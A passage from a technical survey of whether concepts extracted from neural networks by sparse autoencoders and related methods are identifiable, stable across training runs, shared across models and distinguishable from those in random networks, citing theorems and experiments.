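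Researchers can try to group the entries that cover different parts of the same curve. Cosine similarity is an unreliable way to do this, because those entries may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to find pairs of entries that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would explain. This recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because many entries respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

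Tiling can also use up entries that rarer concepts need. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common manifold took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. This happens only if extra entries keep improving the reconstruction of the manifold for long enough. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped tiling early and the problem disappeared. GPT-2's circles also vary in radius, depending on how strongly the feature is active, so they may not cause this problem. But Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case is typical of real networks.

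## The view that the method supplies the concepts

Hindupur and colleagues showed that each kind of autoencoder finds the shapes that its design allows. Sceptics conclude more broadly that concepts come from the assumptions built into a method, so recovering them is weak evidence about the network. They argue that embeddings alone don't determine a single set of concepts, and that people easily see patterns in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. They also complain that researchers rarely test their methods on cases where there is nothing to find.

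### Two dictionaries for one table

The two-neuron example with red and blue shapes is a simple case of the problem. Suppose the four images are equally common. Independent component analysis then finds colour and shape, because knowing that an image is red doesn't help predict its shape. The neurons' axes aren't independent, because whenever neuron 1 gives 2 or −2, neuron 2 gives 0.

A sparse autoencoder with four entries would instead learn the combinations, such as "red circle", because encoding with them takes less total weight. Both dictionaries rebuild the table exactly.

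Each answer is the only correct one under its own assumption. A method that assumes independence will always return colour and shape, and one that assumes sparsity will always return the combinations, so a sceptic would not be persuaded by the consistency of either method's results. Nothing in the table favours either assumption. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns of the same problem in language models, where correlated or nested factors can support very different dictionaries.

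Bhalla and colleagues point out that even what counts as recovering a curved concept depends on whether the method treats concepts as directions or as points.

### The impossibility theorem

A representation of an image is disentangled if changing one factor of the image changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method is guaranteed to learn such a representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

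Let z be a list of two or more independent, continuous factors. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor in z. The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The factors now form a round cloud.
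3. Rotate the cloud so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A round cloud has the same distribution after any rotation.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

Suppose the factors are the size and brightness of a dot, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. Then f turns (0.84, 0.5) into about (0.76, 0.76), and (0.84, 0.84) into about (0.5, 0.92). Changing only the brightness therefore changes both of the new numbers.

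If one program draws dots from a list of factors z, another can start from the list f(z), undo f and draw the same dots. The two programs produce the same images with the same frequency, so someone who sees only the images can't tell which list holds the real factors. A representation that is disentangled for one list is entangled for the other.

The theorem allows for every process that could generate images, including very contrived ones. Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that rules out most of these processes, and conclude that researchers should state which assumptions they rely on. The function f is also usually nonlinear. If an embedding is a linear function of its factors, the alternatives must also be linear, and a rotation preserves the factors' independence only in special cases, such as when they are Gaussian.

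### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods work in practice. The best known is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over a short list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to redraw the image from a random sample. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

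The expected value E rewards accurate redrawing. The KL divergence penalises codes that differ from p(z), a distribution in which the numbers are independent Gaussians. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. A larger β limits the information in the code, which is meant to make the network give each factor its own number. But p(z) is the same in every direction, so it favours no particular set of axes, and any preference must come from another part of the design.

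The experiment covered the β-VAE and five related methods on seven image collections with known factors. Each method had six settings for the strength of its penalty, with 50 random starting points for each setting, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point, which often led a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

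Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs that had turned out well by chance. Settings chosen with labels did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the images and the disentanglement measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% when the images changed, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the measures sometimes differ on what counts as disentangled.

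These results count against the methods tested, but the models were small and learned their representations from scratch, mostly on simple artificial images. Concepts extracted from a large pretrained encoder might depend less on chance.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

The main reply to the impossibility theorem is to add assumptions. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) applies classical results to the embeddings of trained networks. It assumes that an embedding is e = Dz, where D is an invertible matrix and z contains the factors, with as many factors as dimensions. Independent component analysis then recovers the factors, apart from order and scale, if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Principal component analysis needs perpendicular directions and uncorrelated factors with unequal variances. It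 fails on the table of red and blue shapes because colour and shape have equal variances.

Factors in photographs are rarely independent. In one of Leemann and colleagues' examples, a classifier misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training pictures had dark backgrounds. Independent component analysis is not guaranteed to separate factors that occur together.

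Leemann and colleagues therefore proposed a different assumption, that small changes in different factors affect different pixels. The colours of a bird's head and wings may be correlated across species, but they occupy different parts of the picture. They proved that this assumption is enough to identify even dependent factors, provided the encoder ignores changes in the image unrelated to the factors. Lighting violates the assumption because it changes the pixels of everything it falls on. A weaker version requires only that the pixel changes be perpendicular.

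Additional data, such as a label for each image, can also help. Leemann and colleagues cite work by Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) that uses this kind of auxiliary variable. Suppose two Gaussian factors, size and brightness, form a round cloud in daytime pictures, but brightness varies three times as much at night. The night pictures then form an ellipse whose long axis gives the direction of brightness.

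Locatello and colleagues (2020) instead used pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. In the two-neuron example, turning a red circle blue changes one factor in the colour-and-shape dictionary but two entries in the dictionary of combinations, where one turns off and another turns on. Such pairs therefore favour the colour-and-shape dictionary, but someone has to know that only a few factors changed between the two images.

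Training a network on labels may also be enough. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study a classifier whose correct answers depend on n′ different weighted sums of the factors. They prove that if the embedding has at least n′ numbers, every optimal network encodes these sums linearly. With fewer numbers, the optimal solution is generally nonlinear, and the factors can't be recovered even as a linear mixture.

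Zhou and Klindt assume sparsity to get from mixtures to single factors. If at most k factors are active at once, and no combination of 2k or fewer factors cancels out in the embedding, then each embedding has only one possible list of active factors. If two different lists gave the same embedding, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k active factors with an embedding of zero, which the second condition rules out.

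They also give conditions under which single neurons would represent single factors. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as factors, no negative activations, and a penalty on high activity. Suppose two independent factors each have a mean and variance of 1. A neuron that tracks one of them has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron with the same variance that mixes both equally has an average of 3, so mixing incurs a larger penalty.

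These theorems refute the claim that concepts can never be recovered without labels, but researchers mostly have to assume that real networks meet the theorems' conditions. Uselis and colleagues' theorem on compositional generalisation has the same limitation, since it assumes near-perfect generalisation. Researchers can check some conditions, such as whether the recovered coordinates are independent, but they can't count a network's true factors without first finding them.

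### When a unique answer is still hard to find

A unique answer is also useful only if training finds it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial embeddings of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each embedding. Up to 100 random directions in 100 dimensions can almost never be combined to cancel out, so if the directions are known, only one set of about 20 features fits each embedding. The autoencoders had to learn the directions, but were given the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

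When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common. This is a hard test, because 20 active features interfere far more in 100 dimensions than eight do in DINOv2's 768. But it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and still miss almost all of the right concepts.

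Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that even a dictionary that never changes may not determine the weights. For example, (2,1) equals both 2(1,0) + (0,1) and (1,0) + (1,1), and each sum uses two entries. They also proved that separately trained autoencoders nearly agree on both entries and weights under three main conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small.
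- Entries that are active in any two typical inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular.
- Entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

This theorem is more practical than most because researchers can estimate its second condition from a trained autoencoder. On artificial data, a modified autoencoder chose almost the same active entries in every run, with an average overlap of 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.113 for ordinary TopK. On activations from real networks, however, the modification reduced agreement. As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between runs is only a prerequisite for finding the network's own concepts, because two runs can share a wrong assumption.

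### Patterns in the strongest examples

Researchers often name a neuron after looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that such names can depend on the dataset the inputs come from. They studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model, which represented each sentence as an embedding of 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events and sentences that began with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

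Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the random samples. The top examples therefore usually did have something in common. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and neurons did no better than random directions.

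The likely explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster, and that each dataset occupies its own part of the space, with different clusters at its edge.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, which is small but much higher than one would expect if the datasets were unrelated.

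The experiment doesn't refute the recent case for neurons in language models, because its BERT "neurons" were coordinates of the last layer's output vector, while Cammarata and others study neurons inside the MLPs. The practical remedy is to write a description using one dataset and test it on another. Tigges and colleagues partly did this by using descriptions to predict activations and write new text. Such tests can expose a bad description, but they can't prove that a description will hold for every kind of input.

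### Pictures that misrepresent neurons

Feature visualisation avoids choosing a dataset by generating an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make these images show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether an input is a photograph or a generated visualisation. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Altering all the visualisations in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

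This matters for anyone auditing a network that another company built, but most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by the visualisation for a class with those produced by photographs of that class. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes. The visualisations therefore led to the right output largely through different activations from those that photographs produce.

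Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activity, and the activity at each, don't determine how it responds to other inputs. Without strong extra assumptions, nobody can guarantee a better prediction of those responses than the value halfway between the extremes. Real neurons may be more predictable than this worst case, but that is only a hope. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

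In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can also mislead. Changing an embedding along a direction can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

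### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed predictive by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar but deeper problem, because some findings are too strong to be chance but also appear in a network with random weights.

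Their remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised networks, called null models, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. When BERT was probed for whether film reviews were positive, every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised networks.

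The null model determines what a test can rule out. Comparison with a randomly weighted network tests whether training matters, and comparison with shuffled labels tests whether the probe could fit any labels at all. Bau and colleagues used random rotations to test whether the neurons' own axes matter, and in AlexNet the neurons clearly matched more concepts than the rotated axes did. P-values are mathematically guaranteed to limit false positives, but only with respect to the null model the researcher chose.

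Korznikov and colleagues designed null models for sparse autoencoders in which either the dictionary entries or the encoder's weights stayed at or near their random starting values. Across several types of autoencoder trained on real language models, these partly random versions did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
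| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading labelled concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result is a serious problem for the tests, since it means high scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right dictionary. The result is weaker evidence that autoencoders learn nothing. One version kept each entry within a cosine of 0.8 of its starting direction, so a learned part could still make up as much as 36% of the entry's squared length. The language models were also fully trained, so even random directions could pick up real structure.

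Null models don't solve non-identifiability, because several explanations can outperform them. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that the other neuron explains it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple.

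A different intervention can separate the explanations. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone can't predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving only the explanation that uses both neurons. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit until such an experiment separates them. In a large network, how to find the right interventions is still an open problem, because alternative pathways may be active only in certain contexts.

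## Whether the same concepts return in other runs and other networks

If the concepts come from the network rather than from the extraction method, repeating the extraction should find them again. If they reflect the world, they should also appear in other networks. If training creates them, untrained networks should lack them.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

A number called the random seed determines a sparse autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed.

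Dictionary entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the dictionary entries and once on the vectors that the encoder uses to compute the entries' weights. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

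Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's entries had no match in any of the other eight autoencoders.

These percentages depend heavily on the autoencoder. Larger dictionaries and more active entries lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of entries were shared, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

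An entry without a match can still be easy to understand. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might not have learned that the model's activations distinguish such citations.

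### Why some entries don't return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, on the same GPT-2 activations. For every entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had an entry whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of the other runs did. Many entries returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the dictionary entries, not the encoder's vectors, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

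The entries that rarely returned mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference in frequency by removing four unstable entries for every stable one, but removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

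Two runs can also describe the same part of the space with different entries. Suppose one dictionary has the entries (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another has

(2,2,−1)/3, (2,−1,2)/3 and (−1,2,2)/3.

The entries in each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between an entry in one set and an entry in the other is 0.67, so no pair counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

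Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable entries of one run lay in much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual entries differed. The subspace's effective dimension was around 60% of that of the whole space, so even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in other runs, which is more convincing.

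Entries may also differ between runs because they stay close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of its training, one of their autoencoders already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its entries still pointed close to where they started. Suppose entries in two runs move towards the same concept while each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction. Random starting directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other and to the concept, so the cosine between the two entries is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they would count as different entries. This would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap between runs.

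Training on more data also makes the same entries more likely to return. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but just 2% of entries had a strict match in it, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has settled. With 50 million tokens, 29% of entries had a strict match.

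Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data become the same, apart from the order of their entries, as both amounts grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that there is only one. More data can't make the solution unique if several dictionaries fit equally well, as in the table of red and blue shapes.

Researchers can still use the entries that do return. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. The recurring entries are a good starting point for anyone who wants to label entries by hand.

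### Archetypal autoencoders

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make dictionaries more stable by requiring each entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings, as in the DINOv2 dictionary with the "Elsewhere" concepts. Entries in an ordinary dictionary can point anywhere in the space, including places far from any real embedding.

In practice, the method averages 32,000 k-means cluster centres, C. In the relaxed version, the dictionary is

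D = WC + Λ.

Each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ lets each entry move a short distance from its average. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

To compare two dictionaries with n entries each, Fel and colleagues calculate

stability = max over pairings of (cos₁ + cos₂ + … + cosₙ) / n,

where each cosine compares an entry with its partner. (The measure also lets an entry match its exact opposite.) A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from order and sign. These are results for DINOv2, averaged over four runs that differed only in their seed:

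| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| ReLU autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal autoencoder is as stable as a classical factorisation but reconstructs the embeddings about as well as TopK. Fel and colleagues suggest that TopK's score of 0.54 means roughly half the concepts return and the rest are new. But the same average could also mean that every entry has a mediocre match.

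### Whether the constraint itself produces the stability

Restricting the results a method can return can always make it repeatable. For example, a program that returned the same dictionary for every network would have a stability of 1, but its output would contain no information about the networks.

Part of the improvement may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' printed code, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each dictionary entry starts at one of the cluster centres. If the four runs used the same centres, they also started with the same dictionary, while the ordinary autoencoders each started with a different random one. The comparison would then mix the effect of the constraint with that of a shared start.

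The archetypal entries are also less spread out. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which divides the total squared length of the entries by the part that lies along their strongest common direction. The stable rank was 5.89 for the archetypal entries and 141.6 for TopK. With entries of length 1, one direction accounts for about 17% of the archetypal entries' squared length (1/5.89), compared with 0.7% for TopK. That direction alone could give two unrelated entries an average cosine of up to 0.17. This raises the score expected by chance, but by far too little to explain a stability of 0.93.

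The theory doesn't settle the question either. Fel and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries with k entries can be:

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k · ε + 2√k · min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖),

where A and A′ are the two tables of embeddings and ε is the most they can differ. If only the seed changes, ε is zero but the other term remains. That term is very large for a big table, so the limit would allow two completely different dictionaries.

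The best evidence that the constraint does more than restrict the method comes from a test with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and trained autoencoders on a network's embeddings of the collages. Each dictionary had as many entries as there were kinds of object, from 9 to 20. They measured how accurately the best entry for each kind indicated whether that kind was in the picture. With DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder scored 94%, TopK 81% and k-means 77%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds, so only the archetypal autoencoder's score is impressive. Clustering alone probably doesn't explain that score, because k-means did much worse.

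### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A concept that is stable across runs could still be specific to one network. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the embeddings of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even when one processes images and another processes text.

Later studies have narrowed this claim, according to a summary in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that a network's width and depth can inflate the usual measures of similarity. After they corrected for this, the remaining similarity was mainly local, meaning that the same inputs were close neighbours in different networks. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) found that images and text align only if they share enough information. Kumar and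 colleagues (2025) argued that networks can behave alike even when their embeddings are organised very differently.

The distances between image embeddings could be the same in two networks even if their concepts differ, at least if concepts are neurons or directions. If you rotate the embeddings of the red and blue shapes by 45 degrees, all the distances stay the same, but colour and shape now each line up with a single neuron. Comparing concepts therefore requires extracting them from each network, or from several at once.

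### One dictionary for several networks

Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with universal sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of concepts for several image models. According to *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), each training step picks one model at random and uses that model's encoder to compute the concept weights for an image. Each model's decoder then has to rebuild that model's embedding from the same weights. This encourages an entry to mean the same thing in every model, but nothing forces the models to activate the same entries when each uses its own encoder.

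SPARC adds such a rule. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied it to DINO's image embeddings and to CLIP's embeddings of both images and captions:

1. For each image and its caption, three encoders each give a score to all 8,192 entries.
2. The method adds up the three scores for each entry and keeps the K entries with the highest totals.
3. Each model keeps its own scores for those entries as weights, with negative scores set to zero. All its other weights are zero.

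Training minimises

Σ error(xˢ, D_s(zˢ)) + λ Σ error(xᵗ, D_t(zˢ)),

where zˢ holds the weights from model s and D_t is the decoder for model t. The first sum rewards each model's weights for rebuilding its own embedding x. The other covers all pairs of different models and rewards the weights from one for rebuilding the embedding of the other.

On a large collection of labelled photographs, SPARC's concepts matched much better across models than those of universal sparse autoencoders, with an alignment score of 0.80 compared with 0.22. The score is a Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, who developed SPARC, ran this comparison using their own measure.

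The score is weak evidence that the models had developed the same concepts independently, because SPARC makes them use the same entries. Suppose K is 1 and the two models are DINO and CLIP. DINO gives entry A a score of 9 and entry B a score of 2, while CLIP gives them 1 and 6. The totals are 10 for A and 8 for B, so both models have to use A, although CLIP alone would have chosen B.

Rebuilding one model's embedding from another's weights is better evidence of shared concepts, since it can't work unless the embeddings contain related information. But two models that process the same photograph will have related information even if they divide it into different concepts. Joint dictionaries are useful for comparing how strongly different models respond to a concept once it is defined. Extracting each model's concepts separately is a better way to find out whether the models share a concept.

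### Shared object dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner and colleagues did this for 162 vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers trained with many different methods. They ran each model on 22,248 photographs of objects, twelve for each of 1,854 categories, and took its embeddings from the layer before the output.

Embeddings from different models have different lengths and axes, so they can't be compared directly. Mahner and colleagues instead calculated how similar each model's embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ were for every pair of images:

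Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a scale chosen for each model. They then used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation to find a table W with 50 columns for which WWᵀ comes close to S. Each column is a dimension that gives every image a non-negative weight. One might give high weights to pictures of animals and another to pictures of food. Since all the models processed the same images, a column from one model can be compared directly with a column from another.

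The Hungarian algorithm matched the columns of each pair of models one to one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the score that shuffled images would give. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated factorisations of the same model had a median score of only 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of what one could realistically expect.

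People looked at the images with the highest weights for a sample of 1,059 dimensions. They could find no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Most of the highly universal dimensions reflected kinds of object rather than just colour or texture. The universal dimensions also resembled biological vision more closely. Models with more of them were better at predicting activity in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out (0.76).

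Architecture, model size and accuracy made no significant difference to universality. Training task and training data seemed to matter more in some comparisons. Among networks trained on the same pictures for different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained to remove noise. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056 for universality, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

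This is the best evidence here that different networks share some concepts, because the method extracted each model's dimensions independently. Raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero, so processing the same photographs isn't enough to produce the result. But the photographs were arranged by everyday category, and many of the models had learned from labels for similar categories, so the agreement may partly reflect how people photograph and classify things. Mahner and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with objects in cluttered scenes and unusual positions. The models' ranking by universality stayed largely the same (a correlation of 0.81).

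The agreement also covers only part of what the models represent. Removing a model-specific dimension distorted a model's table of similarities about as much as removing a universal one. A 50-dimension factorisation can't show whether the thousands of finer concepts in a sparse dictionary recur as well.

### Readable concepts in untrained networks

Untrained networks had almost no shared object dimensions, but sparse autoencoders can find many readable entries in them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared trained models with several random versions. One version replaced every weight with a random number but kept the average and spread of the weights in each matrix. Another randomised everything except the vectors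 that represent each token at the input and output.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on all of these models. They had a language model describe a sample of the entries and then use each description to predict which words in a text had activated the entry. In many settings, especially with larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, and the quality of reconstruction was also similar. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the descriptions then predicted activity hardly better than chance.

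The control suggests that readable entries can come from the input words themselves. Even in an untrained network, a word normally starts with the same vector every time it occurs. If the layers preserve enough of that vector, an autoencoder can find an entry for the word, and a description such as "the word 'dog'" will predict that entry's activity very well.

Heap and colleagues used a simple model to show how such structure can survive random weights. Suppose an input is a sum of a few dictionary entries plus noise:

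x = Dz + noise.

Here D is the dictionary and most of the weights z are zero. Multiplying x by any matrix M gives

Mx = (MD)z + M · noise.

The result is still a sparse sum with the same weights, but its dictionary is MD instead of D. A weight that stood for "dog" before still does, so an untrained, random matrix can pass on a readable "dog" concept. In other simulations, random networks with nonlinear steps seemed to make their inputs sparser, but Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in real transformers.

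### What still separates trained from untrained

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in the range of words that activate an entry. They measured this range with entropy, which is zero if all of an entry's activity falls on one word and increases as the activity spreads over more words. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, though. The control with random word vectors also had high entropy, because its entries responded to no word in particular.

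The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks that process chess games than from random ones. A network has to combine information to represent a useful chess concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, because no single move in the record stands for it.

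Korznikov and colleagues compared partly random autoencoders with ordinary, fully trained ones, all applied to trained networks, and repeated the comparison with three seeds. The fully trained autoencoders gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons. They also did better in 21 of 30 comparisons at reading a labelled concept from a single entry, and in 20 of 30 at editing facts. Training the dictionary therefore helps, although often by less than one would expect if it were finding the network's true concepts.

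They also compared trained and completely random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at photographs that activated rarely used entries. Some trained entries in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They only inspected the photographs by eye, so the comparison gives a rough impression of how well the results for language carry over to images.

### Experiments that could settle these questions

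Researchers could test where the stability of archetypal autoencoders comes from by splitting the images in half, computing cluster centres separately for each half, and starting W at random in every run. They should also compare the two sets of centres before training any dictionary. If the trained dictionaries agree much better than the centres do, neither a shared starting W nor the clustering can explain that agreement.

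To test why vision models agree, researchers could compare networks trained on very different data. They could train one without labels on video from cameras that nobody aims, such as those mounted on vehicles, and another on ordinary photographs. They could then extract concepts from each network separately and compare them on the same test images. If dimensions for objects appear in both, human labels and photographers' choices are unlikely to be the cause.

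For untrained language models, the most useful test would be to remove the part of each entry's activity that the current word alone predicts, then check how well the descriptions predict the rest in both trained and random networks. If the score stays high in trained networks but falls to chance in random ones, the remaining concepts must depend on what the network learned to do with context.

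## Whether people and labelled data recognise the concepts

A concept can appear in every run and still mean nothing to people. The most direct check is to show people images that activate the concept, then ask what the images have in common or which new images will also activate it. Studies of single neurons and of CRAFT's parts did this, and their results depended heavily on how hard the task was.

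Human judgements are also slow to collect. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), volunteers took 25 minutes on average to describe two entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and predict where in a picture each would be active. At that rate, one person would need about 2,560 hours for all 12,288 entries. Researchers therefore use substitutes for human judgement. They measure how similar the images that activate an entry are, compare the entry's activity with existing labels, or have a language model describe the entry and predict its activity.

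### Similarity among an entry's images

If an entry stands for one thing, the images that activate it should resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into the monosemanticity score, or MS. A separate image encoder supplies the similarity sᵢⱼ of every pair of images, which is the cosine between their embeddings. The entry's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine how much each pair counts:

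MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

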